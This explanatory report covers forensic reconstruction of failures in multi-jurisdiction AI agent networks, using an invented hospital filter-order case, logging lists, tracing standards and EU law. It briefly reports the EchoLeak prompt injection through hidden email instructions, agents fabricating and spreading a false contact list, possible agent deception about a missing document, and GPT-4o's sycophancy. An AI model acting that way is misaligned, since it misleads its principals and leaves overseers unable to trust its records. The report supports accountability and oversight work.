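# Reconstructing what happened after a failure in an agent network spanning several jurisdictions

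## What has to be reconstructed, and an example to work with

Incident reconstruction means establishing what happened and why after something has gone wrong. Investigators of plane crashes, market crashes and computer break-ins rely on records that machines keep automatically. Companies now let their AI agents deal with agents that other companies run, sometimes in other countries, and when something goes wrong, each company holds only some of the records.

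An agent is software, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. The language model only produces text. A program around it turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model as text. Many of these actions are tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a payment service or a database.

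An agent network consists of agents, run by one or more parties, that pass tasks, messages or data to one another. Reid and colleagues define a link between two agents as any channel through which one affects the other, so a file that both can open counts as a link, just as a message does.

An agent's operator is the company or person that runs it and must answer for it. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The two are often the same, but when a travel company runs a booking agent for a customer, the company is the operator and the customer is the principal. When one agent hands part of its task to another, it also passes on some of the principal's authority. The delegation chain is the ordered list of who passed authority to whom.

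A log is a time-stamped record of events that one system keeps. An agent's log can be unusually detailed. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, found the model's written reasoning, the messages and the tool calls in a single transcript file.

Investigators use logs to reconstruct the causal chain, the series of events that led to the harm, each helping to cause the next. The chain can start well before the agent's last action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes into flaws in how developers trained or built the agent, conditions in its surroundings (such as a misleading web page), and errors in how the agent read its situation or chose an action. The causal chain may differ from the delegation chain, because an agent to which nobody delegated anything can still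 supply a sentence that misleads another agent.

### The filter order

In this invented case, a hospital in Germany runs a purchasing agent built on a US company's language model. The agent requests 1,200 filters at 15 euros each, 18,000 euros in all, from the agent of a broker in Singapore. The broker's agent instead orders 1,200 boxes of 100 filters each from the sales agent of a supplier in India. A payment service in the United Kingdom pays the supplier 1.8 million euros from the hospital's account, which is the right price for 120,000 filters. Nine days before the order, the supplier's agent had sent the broker's agent a message saying that the supplier counts quantities in boxes, and the broker's agent had stored it as a note. The hospital notices the error after 40 days.

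The note may well have been true. If the supplier does count in boxes, an agent that used the note properly would have divided by 100 and ordered 12 boxes. Every company's ordering records would contain the same number, 1,200, and only the unit would have changed. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence, where two agents attach different meanings to the same word, field or unit. They describe the resulting failure as silent because each agent acts consistently on its own reading and neither system reports an error.

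Parts of this case already happen in ordinary business. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators with suppliers at scale, under binding terms. Reid and colleagues write that suppliers still used human negotiators in mid-2026, but they expect agents on both sides in the near term. A purchase that passes through three companies' agents without anyone watching is therefore only a little ahead of common practice.

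If each company kept reasonable logs, the records would divide roughly as follows.

| Party | What its records would contain | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (Germany) | The request for 1,200 filters at 15 euros; later, the charge of 1.8 million euros | The stored note; the order in boxes |
| Model company (US) | The text that the hospital's agent sent to the model, and the model's replies | Everything after the request left the hospital |
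| Broker (Singapore) | The hospital's request; the stored note; the order for 1,200 boxes | The hospital's instructions to its own agent; the reason for the supplier's message |
| Supplier (India) | The message about boxes; the order for 1,200 boxes | The hospital's request for single filters |
| Payment service (UK) | The payment instruction, the amount, the payee and the time | The quantity that the hospital wanted and the price it expected |

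### What an investigator must establish

The most basic facts to reconstruct are which messages the agents exchanged, what they ordered and what the payment service paid. The sequence of events comes next. It matters a great deal whether the broker's agent stored the note before or after it placed the order, but the two entries that would settle this may come from machines whose clocks show different times.

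The investigator must also find out who or what acted. Logs tend to show the last actor in a chain and omit the earlier ones. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log contains B's call but no sign that A started the task. In the filter case, the supplier's log would likewise show an order from the broker's agent and perhaps no trace of a hospital.

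Whether the actor had authority is a separate question, and ordinary logs provide little evidence of it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, points out that a typical entry reads "payment executed", with nothing to connect the payment to anyone's wish, approval or delegation. Authority can also change while an agent is working. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit. An investigator who compared the deal only with the first day's limit would find nothing wrong.

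*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) narrows the questions about actor and authority to two that cryptographic evidence could settle: which company released these exact bytes, and did the company before it in the chain authorise this particular handover? Here the hospital authorised a purchase through the broker, but a signature on the handover would not show whether that covered a purchase a hundred times larger, which depends on the terms of the authority. Longer chains make this worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of an "accountability vacuum" between the person who first stated a wish and the agent that carries it out, since nobody can reasonably expect the person to check on agents several steps away.

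Last, the investigator must say what caused the harm. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways this can fail. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The filter case could fail in any of these ways. If the broker's log is missing, the hospital has a request for 1,200 filters and a bill for 120,000, but no record of what happened in between. Even with every log available, people could still disagree about whether the fault lay in the wording of the note, the broker's agent's use of it, or a payment that nobody compared with the original price. Research on failure attribution addresses what "cause" should mean in such a disagreement.

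### Who is asking

How much of this an investigator needs depends on who the investigator is. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence in agent systems, points out that different questions about an incident carry different standards of proof. A criminal court in Singapore, India or the United Kingdom, for instance, requires stronger proof than a civil court in the same country.

An operator mostly wants to stop the fault and limit the loss. The hospital needs to know whether it can get the money back and whether its agent is still placing orders like this one. It can search its own systems without anyone's permission, but it cannot reverse the deal alone. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has committed its company to another company, undoing the commitment depends on cooperation, contract or the courts, all of which move at human speed. After 40 days the supplier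 may already have shipped the filters.

Regulators ask whether a company met its duties. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that the US accounting law SOX and the European payments directive PSD2 require transactions to be attributable, authorised and open to audit. Ezell and colleagues report that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and analyse its root cause, but did not explain how to do the analysis or what information to use. A regulator may care less about the single overpayment than about whether the broker's agent treats other customers' orders the same way.

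A prosecutor has to tie an offence to a person, and usually has to prove what that person knew or intended. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Visibility into AI Agents* that enforcers would need ways to identify the users behind agents that cause harm. In the filter case, much would depend on why the sales agent sent the message about boxes. The message may have been a catalogue detail sent in good faith, but if someone at the supplier had set up the agent to send it so that brokers' agents would over-order, this begins to look like fraud. The wording would be the same either way, so the text of the message cannot settle the question. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) met a similar difficulty in their experiments. When an agent wrongly reported that nobody had provided a document, an outside observer could not tell an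 honest mistake from deception without the logs of what happened on that agent's own machine.

A civil claimant needs to establish who should pay. The hospital might sue the broker, the supplier or both, and it need not prove a crime, but it will have trouble getting the evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026), a study of liability mainly under US law, observes that the company most likely to be liable also controls the main evidence. It recommends that courts respond to missing or doctored logs with existing tools, such as penalties for destroying evidence or shifting the burden of proof. These tools help a claimant who has already brought the right company before a court, but are less useful to one who does not yet know whose agent went wrong. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a traveller asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through the traveller's own agent, a booking agency's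 and an airline's, and the traveller receives a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller cannot tell where to ask for a refund.

Safety investigators leave blame aside because people cooperate more fully when they do not fear punishment. According to EASA's *Understanding aircraft accident investigations*, aviation investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it in future. Britain's AAIB (2018) considers it inappropriate to use its reports to assign fault or determine liability. For AI, this role exists mainly in proposals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended an independent agency that would look for root causes and issue safety recommendations. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a similar plan for Utah. In the filter case, a safety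 investigator could finish by recommending that every order state its unit, without deciding who owes the hospital anything.

### Why this is harder than debugging one program

A programmer debugging an ordinary program has the code, the log and the input in one place, and can usually reproduce the failure by running the program again. In the filter case, these materials are not all in one place, and an investigator can't count on a rerun to reproduce the failure.

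No party holds all the records. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that a tool's provider sees only the part of an agent's activity that concerns its own service, and this is true of the payment service here. The hospital does not fully control even its own agent's records. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single agent may combine a model, plug-ins, a search system and sub-agents from several suppliers, any of which may hold the log an investigator needs. The investigator's conclusions therefore depend on what they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows one incident through three levels of access to the system and shows that each level supports different conclusions. Some difficulties would remain even if all the logs were joined. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs of agents serving different principals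 and found contradictory filings by two parties to the same deal, as well as final records that nobody could trace back to an instruction.

Outputs vary between runs because a language model normally picks each piece of its text partly by chance. Reid and colleagues add that small changes in the wording of a request can alter what the model does. If the broker gives its agent the same request and the same note again, the agent may order 12 boxes. That would show that the agent sometimes gets the conversion right, but not how often it gets it wrong or whether the note was harmless on the day.

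Influence also passes through stored text, sometimes long after it was written. Reid and colleagues recount a real case from AI Village, a project in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, went to look for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for the list for four days while humans told them it did not exist. An investigator could not fully explain this from the agents' messages alone, because the error also spread through the file.

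Agents rarely check a false note before passing it on. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not see an agent go back to a source to test another agent's factual claim in any of their runs. The scenarios were staged, so the result does not give a rate for commercial systems, but it covered agents built on current models from several companies. For the filter case, this means that an investigator who collects only the logs from the day of the order will find that an agent turned filters into boxes for no visible reason. The record that explains the change dates from nine days before the order. It is 49 days old by the time the hospital notices, and it may no longer exist, depending on how long the broker and the supplier keep their records.

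The companies that dealt with one another also fall under four legal systems (Germany, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom), and the model company's records add a fifth, the United States. A court order from one of these countries does not by itself give access to a company's files in another, and the procedure for obtaining records abroad depends on whether anyone suspects a crime. Other countries may not accept an agent's verified identity either. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of China's system for registering agents, notes that an identity verified in China is not automatically valid under the EU's framework for electronic identity, and that no mutual recognition agreements exist for agents.

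Aviation solved a comparable problem by treaty. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may take part. That arrangement depends on the accident having a location. The failure in this example has no single location, because the broker's agent misread the quantity in Singapore or on a rented server somewhere else, the money left through a British company, and the loss fell in Germany.

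## What each company should record, and how long it should keep it

An investigator can use only the records that someone chose to make and keep before anything went wrong. In the filter case, five organisations in five countries made that choice separately, with little reason to think about the others. Ezell and colleagues suggest choosing what to record by listing the possible causes of an incident, then working back to the information that would confirm or rule out each one.

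### Working back from causes to records

Flaws from an agent's training and design, which Ezell and colleagues call system factors, persist from one use to the next, so a single flaw can cause many incidents. The flaw may lie in the training data, the feedback and methods used in training, the system prompt (standing instructions the developer gives the model before any request) or the scaffolding (the program around the model). In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

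Contextual factors are features of the particular situation, such as an unclear task, or a tool that fails or gives the agent more access than it needs. Cognitive errors can occur when the agent takes in an input, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out. Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe observable behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind behind it.

In the filter case, the broker's agent turned single filters into boxes, which looks like an error of understanding but doesn't explain why the error happened. The scaffolding may have put the note into the model's input without the supplier's name, so that a remark about one supplier's habits looked like a general rule. Or the hospital's request may have given a number without a unit. Investigators could check the first explanation against the scaffolding's logs and the second against the text of the request.

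Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the causes investigators can use it to test in this way. The model's written reasoning, responses and actions help with all of these causes. Users' prompts, outside information and tool details help with contextual factors, while change logs and scaffolding logs help with system factors. A broker that kept its agent's messages but not its scaffolding logs might therefore never establish whether the supplier's name had gone missing.

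Some of this information would go into every incident report. Developers and operators would keep the rest and hand it over if an investigator asked.

| Kind of information | In every report | Available to investigators on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that bear on the incident and are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times, locations, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the identity of each component |
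| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation; the exact model and system version; settings that are not sensitive, such as random seeds | Details of design, training, testing and safety measures; a log of changes for each version; in serious cases, access to the scaffolding code or the model itself |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, functions and instructions; what it gives access to; what it requires for access; what it collects about users | What the agent tried to do with the tool; what came back; how the agent gained access; the tool's state before, during and after use; any errors |

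The "state" of a tool could be the contents of a shopping cart, which is close to what the hospital would want to see. Much of the information about tools is already public. A link is enough for that information, but Ezell and colleagues recommend linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident. If the supplier had changed its pack sizes during the 40 days, for example, its current catalogue page would mislead anyone trying to work out what the note meant.

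Public information alone is often not enough to establish the cause of a failure. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. When Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the public accounts, they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

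### Memory, delegation and messages between agents

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) extends the list for security incidents, in which somebody attacks or tampers with an agent. Two of its authors compiled the extended list from the advice of 23 experts in universities and industry. The main additions are everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, the full delegation chain with the points where trust changes, and all messages between agents.

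The memory records would help the hospital most. A complete activity log would show that the note was in the model's input on the day of the order, but it might not show where the note came from. Pustozerova and colleagues propose that companies record the origin of all outside data an agent uses. Companies would also keep a version number for each data source, or a full copy if the source has no versions or the agent can change it. With these records, an investigator could trace the order to the note, and the note to the supplier's message nine days earlier.

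Several items on the list cover both what was planned and what happened: how much autonomy the agent was allowed and how much it exercised, which tools it had and which it used, and which agents were expected to take part and which did. An agent makes many of these choices while it runs, so a design document is weak evidence of what happened. Even if the broker's design document required its agent to ask a person before placing an order above 100,000 euros, only a record from the day could show whether the agent asked.

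Companies also need to record whose permissions an agent used for each tool call, since it may act with a user's access rights or its own. The entries have to make clear to a reader what the agent did. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent operating a web page, where the log may record a click on a certain region of the screen, but the investigator needs to know that the agent clicked "approve".

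Both lists rest on expert judgement. Neither group tested whether investigators could solve a case with the records it recommended. Pustozerova and colleagues also do not settle which items should be compulsory, or how much activity before and after an incident a company must log.

### An architecture for several companies

A list of this kind tells one company what to keep about its own agent. The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz covers several companies, without a central observer. The user, the agent and each outside service record their own behaviour, and a shared trace identifier lets an auditor find the records that belong to one request. The design therefore requires less trust in any single party, and each company can keep its records in its own country.

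The draft proposes four types of record. Interaction records capture what users and agents tell one another, including prompts, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents. These would include the hospital's request for 1,200 filters. Action records capture calls to tools and services, such as the order and the payment. Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, for what purpose and within what limits.

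Authorisation transition records list each change to an agent's permissions, including the old permission, the new one, the event that triggered the change and the party responsible. In chronological order, they show which permissions were in force at any moment. Reid and colleagues imagined a case in which a buyer lowers an agent's spending limit halfway through a negotiation, and these records would show which limit applied at each point.

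Kühlewind and Birkholz want actions recorded at the boundary where they take effect. A payment service, for example, would record the instruction it received, which may differ from the one an agent reported sending. They also want a body separate from the agent to keep the records, because an agent's own records cannot by themselves prove anything to an outsider. Alternatively, each operator can run its own store and send copies to the agent it is dealing with. This requires more trust in the operators, but in the filter case the hospital could have a copy of the broker's records that the broker could not delete.

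If the supplier had followed the draft, its record of the order might have looked like the one below. The field names come from the draft's samples, where they are placeholders. The samples have no equivalent of the last row.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| event_id | act-001 |
| trace_id | trace-filters |
| parent_id | int-001 (the hospital's request to the broker) |
| timestamp | Date and time of the order, by the supplier's clock |
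| type | Action |
| actor | The broker's agent |
| on_behalf_of | The hospital |
| action | Request to the supplier's sales agent to create an order |
| delegation_chain | Hospital, hospital's agent, broker's agent |
| authorization | Permission to place orders, with an expiry time |
| order details (added here) | 1,200 boxes of 100 filters, at 1,500 euros a box |

This record names the hospital, which an ordinary supplier's log might not. An investigator who compared it with the hospital's request for 1,200 single filters at 15 euros each would see the mismatch at once, but only because of the added row. The draft's sample action record, which is for a calendar, gives the operation (creating an event) but not the event's contents. A record on the same pattern would show that the broker's agent had created an order, but not the quantity or the unit.

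The permission gives just as little detail, since "place orders" covers both 12 boxes and 1,200. A delegation record can include limits, although the only one in the draft's sample is an expiry time. If the hospital had set a limit of 18,000 euros in the delegation record, an auditor could have seen immediately that the order exceeded the broker's authority.

The record also does not link to the note. Its parent_id points to the hospital's request, which prompted the order. The supplier's message belonged to an earlier exchange, which would have had its own trace identifier, and none of the four record types is specifically for an agent reading its own memory. The records would show that the agent read the note only if the broker had built the memory as a tool that records each request. To explain its agent's orders, a broker would therefore need the memory records that Pustozerova and colleagues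 recommend as well as the four types in the draft.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or with operators who collude across all the roles. It also does not address the aims of the model behind the agent. Refusal to record is the most practical worry in the filter case, because the draft binds no one, including a supplier in India.

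The draft is an individual submission with no official standing. This version, dated 7 September 2026, expires on 11 March 2027. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group, which could turn such ideas into standards (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

The IETF held a session on the proposed group at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside 30 of the session's 90 minutes for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of particular technical solutions. Flanagan (2026) describes the meeting in a 1 December post, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, but reports no decision on a working group.

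One objection to the proposal is that much of its design builds on OAuth, a standard for giving one service limited permission to act on another, which companies with older or simpler systems may not use. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the draft charter in May, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use other methods, such as cookies or API keys (passwords for software). A chain through several companies could easily contain such a step.

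### What EU law requires

With no standard in place, companies' duties to keep records come from law and contract. For the hospital in Germany, the obvious source is the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the companies that provide them and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that none of these articles prescribes fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A company could therefore comply fully without recording how a note entered its agent's memory.

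Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, it has applied since 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements in Chapter III of the Act, including the logging rules. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

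The duty to report therefore took effect at least 16 months before the duty to keep the logs that a report would draw on. In the meantime, it is debatable which systems the reporting duty covers, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk are also in Chapter III.

The hospital would probably gain little from these articles even after 2028. Buying supplies is not among the uses in Annex III, and a purchasing agent does not become a medical device just because a hospital runs it. The duty to report also applies only to serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that cause death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A lawyer would have to argue that an overpayment of nearly 1.8 million euros is serious harm to property. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a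 security breach that causes none of these harms falls outside the duty, even if an attacker has badly compromised the agent.

The US model company may have separate duties. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the code the EU's most detailed guidance on incident reporting. Its drafters accepted that nobody can reconstruct the facts of an incident purely in retrospect. In the filter case, however, the model company saw nothing after the request left the hospital, so even a complete and accurate report of what it saw could end before the mistake.

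### Forty days

Companies that run models publish their own retention periods. When Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

The table shows which records would be left on day 40, when the hospital notices the error, if every party followed the same rule. By then the supplier's message is already 49 days old. The 45-day period is invented for comparison.

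| Retention period | The message about boxes | The order and payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never stored | Never stored |
| 30 days | Deleted 19 days earlier | Deleted 10 days earlier |
| 45 days | Deleted 4 days earlier | 5 days left |
| Six months | About 130 days left | About 140 days left |

Under the 30-day rule, all the records are deleted before anyone knows there is a problem to investigate. The two-year period would not apply, because a mistaken order for filters breaks no usage policy. The 45-day rule could mislead the investigator, who would find a complete set of records from the day of the order and no sign that the explanation had been deleted four days before the search.

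In practice, the parties would follow different rules for how long to keep records. Accounting law usually makes companies keep invoices and payment records for years, so the hospital could easily prove what it paid. But the agents' messages and the models' inputs, which would explain why it paid so much, are the records most likely to disappear.

The note might still be in the memory of the broker's agent on day 40, but without the log an investigator could not tell who had supplied it or whether the agent had rewritten it since. A broker could guard against this by counting the retention period from the last time the agent used a stored note, instead of from the day the message arrived. The record of where the note came from would then last at least as long as the note could do harm.

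An operator can save its own copy of every prompt and reply for as long as the law allows, rather than rely on the model company's, because they all pass through the operator's scaffolding. This is especially important for a hospital that has chosen zero retention by the model company to protect its patients, since the hospital's log is then the only one.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. Extension works only if someone notices the problem before the logs are deleted. If a company deletes a file on day 30, a request from the hospital on day 40 can't bring it back. Neither can a preservation order, which only forbids a company to delete what it still has.

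They also suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as online purchases. A sensible minimum for a purchasing agent would be the time it normally takes to deliver the goods, send the invoice and check the accounts, which is more than thirty days in many businesses. Six months would easily cover the filter case, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that it may be too short when an attacker gradually plants false material in an agent's memory.

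### The case for recording less

Logs of agents can be more revealing than most business records. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without the employer finding out. The second person discloses all of this in a single instruction. If services can also link the activities of a person's agents, someone could piece together much of that person's life. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping everything in case of an incident.

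Records can also expose business secrets. In the sample record above, the supplier can see from the delegation chain that the broker's customer is the hospital, and could use this to offer the hospital a direct deal next time. A log of the broker's messages would show what the broker pays each supplier. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident on purpose, so that the victim has to disclose confidential information in its report. Their own list includes the authentication tokens that agents use for tools, and anyone who stole a log containing a token that still worked could act as the agent.

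Legal uncertainty also discourages record-keeping because, as Ezell and colleagues note, companies do not know what liability they might create by documenting an incident. Storage costs money as well. Scaffolding often resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a naive log repeats the same text many times. Pustozerova and colleagues treat efficient storage as an unsolved research problem.

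Kühlewind and Birkholz propose several ways to limit the exposure. A shared record could contain only a hash of a message, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters the text. The message would stay with its owner. Companies could encrypt trace identifiers so only a chosen auditor can read them. A company could also replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code at the border between two organisations and keep the key, so the supplier would see the code instead of the hospital's name.

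Each of these protections makes the investigator depend on somebody's cooperation. To learn who was behind the order, the investigator would have to get the key from the broker in Singapore. A hash can prove that a message produced later is the original, but it cannot restore a message its owner has deleted. If the broker kept hashes for two years but texts for only 30 days, the hospital could prove that the supplier had sent a message without ever learning that it was about boxes.

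Companies can ease much of the conflict by separating what they keep from what they disclose. Ezell and colleagues do this by reserving complete logs for investigators, and Pustozerova and colleagues similarly separate evidence from reports. They point to aviation, where EU law requires reporting, the removal of names, and protection from punishment for those who report. Stored records can still be stolen and cost money to keep, so companies still have to decide what to delete early.

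The records that would explain the filter order are small and contain almost no personal data: the supplier's message, the note, the hospital's request, the order with its unit, and the time of each. A broker could keep records like these for years and delete the bulky remainder after a few months. It would have to select them by type, such as every write to memory and every order, because nobody there would have marked a message about boxes as important on the day it arrived.

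## Following a request and its data from one agent to the next

Even if every party to the filter order keeps good records, an investigator has to work out which records belong together. The broker's agent may have handled hundreds of requests that day, and the payment service millions. Engineers at large internet companies faced this problem well before anyone ran AI agents. They addressed it with distributed tracing, in which each request carries an identifier that every system working on the request writes into its records.

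Tracing could connect the hospital's request to the payment, but would not by itself connect either to the note about boxes, which came from an earlier exchange. An investigator needs provenance for that, meaning a record of which data, activities and parties produced a given piece of data.

### How tracing works

Much of today's tracing software follows a design that Google made for its own use. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes internet services made of modules that different teams wrote, perhaps in different programming languages, and that could run on many thousands of machines at several sites. When a search was slow, engineers could not explain the delay from any single machine's log.

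Dapper and its successors record spans. A span is one timed operation, such as a database query, with a pointer to its parent, the operation that caused it. All the spans for one request make up a trace, and the pointers link them into a tree. Google kept the burden low by recording only a sample of requests and putting the recording code in a few shared libraries. The sample still came to more than a terabyte a day, according to a summary on the website High Scalability.

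Google owned both ends of every call that Dapper traced. Companies that deal with one another need a common way to pass on the identifier, and for years each maker of tracing software had its own. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, sets a format for a header, a short line of information that software sends along with a web request. One of its examples is:

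`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version (00) | 2 digits | The version of the format |
| Trace identifier (0af7…) | 32 digits | The whole trace; stays the same from one service to the next |
| Parent identifier (b7ad…) | 16 digits | The caller's operation that sent this request |
| Flags (01) | 2 digits | Whether the caller may have recorded its part |

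The digits are hexadecimal (0 to 9 and a to f), which gives 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible trace identifiers. A company can pick one at random without consulting anyone, and the chance that another company picks the same one is negligible.

A service that receives a request first checks for this header. If the header is missing or unreadable, the service creates a new trace identifier and starts a new trace. Otherwise it keeps the trace identifier, gives its own operation a new 16-digit identifier, and records the identifier in the header's parent field as that operation's parent. When it calls another service, it sends the same trace identifier and puts its own operation's identifier in the parent field. A second header, tracestate, can carry entries that only a particular maker's software can interpret.

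Only the headers travel between companies. Each company keeps its own spans, and an investigator who later obtains them can fit them together.

### The filter order as a tree

Suppose that every party passed the header on and kept its spans, and that the broker's agent sent the payment instruction. The trace would then look roughly like this, with short numbers in place of the 16-digit identifiers.

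| Span | Recorded by | Operation | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | The hospital's agent works on restocking filters | None |
| 2 | Hospital | It calls its language model | 1 |
| 3 | Hospital | It sends the broker a request for 1,200 filters | 1 |
| 4 | Broker | The broker's agent handles the request | 3 |
| 5 | Broker | It reads its stored notes | 4 |
| 6 | Broker | It calls its language model | 4 |
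| 7 | Broker | It orders 1,200 boxes from the supplier | 4 |
| 8 | Supplier | The sales agent accepts the order | 7 |
| 9 | Broker | The broker's agent instructs the payment service | 4 |
| 10 | Payment service | It pays the supplier 1.8 million euros | 9 |

Starting from the payment, an investigator can follow the parent pointers from span 10 through 9, 4, 3 and 1 back to the hospital. The pointers also show that the hospital's request came before the order, even if the two companies' clocks disagree. Spans 5 and 6 have the same parent, so the pointers do not show whether the agent read its notes before or after it called the model. The investigator needs the timestamps to determine that, and here they come from the broker's own machines.

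The header consists of meaningless numbers and does not name the companies that hold the rest of the trace, and there is no directory for looking up a trace identifier. An investigator who starts at the supplier therefore has to learn from that company's business records that the order came from the broker, then go to the broker to learn about the hospital.

The header also does not prove authority, because nobody signs it and any sender can copy an identifier it has seen elsewhere. If both companies are honest, a matching trace identifier is good evidence that two records belong together, but investigators need signed delegation chains to establish whether the hospital had authorised the order. A parent in the trace is only a caller, and may have done nothing wrong. According to Papers We Love, a site that summarises computing research, one of Dapper's limits was that it often identified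 the slow component without proving the root cause.

### What the spans of an agent contain

The operation descriptions in the tree above make the error obvious, because span 3 shows 1,200 filters and span 7 shows 1,200 boxes. Real spans may not include those quantities, depending on settings that most companies don't change.

The main common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that makes software for collecting traces. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields in a span, so that different companies' tools can read one another's records. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires a span for running an agent to give the type of operation and the provider of the model. The span should also give the agent's identifier, name and version, the model requested and the conversation's identifier, where these are available. Recommended fields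 include the model that actually replied, its settings and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* walks through a trace from a coding assistant, in which the top span covers the agent's run and the spans below it each cover one call to the model or one use of a tool.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* classes the text of messages to and from the model, the system prompt and the tool definitions as "opt-in", so they are not recorded by default, and warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. Tool arguments, the details an agent passes to a tool, are also left out by default. According to *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026), the setting that controls this starts at "no content". It adds that prompts can be too large for many storage systems and that a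 tracing supplier may guard data less closely than a company guards its own database.

With the default settings, the trace of the filter order could be complete and still leave out the error. An investigator would learn which model the broker's agent called, how long the call took, how many tokens it used, and that the agent then used its ordering tool. The quantity and unit would be in the tool's arguments, which the trace would not include. According to Holloran, the conventions suggest that companies running live systems upload the content to separate storage. A broker could do this for orders and leave a reference in the span, which would give an investigator the text without showing it to every engineer who looks at a trace.

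The conventions may also cover the moment when the agent read the note. Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the current version defines spans for memory operations, as well as for planning and running a workflow, but that these spans appear only if the software that runs the agent produces them. Adding this recording code to an agent framework (a ready-made kit for building agents) takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), and the project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of the work.

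Model companies have begun to supply some spans themselves. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers send traces from its platform to their own monitoring tools.

### Whether the conventions are stable

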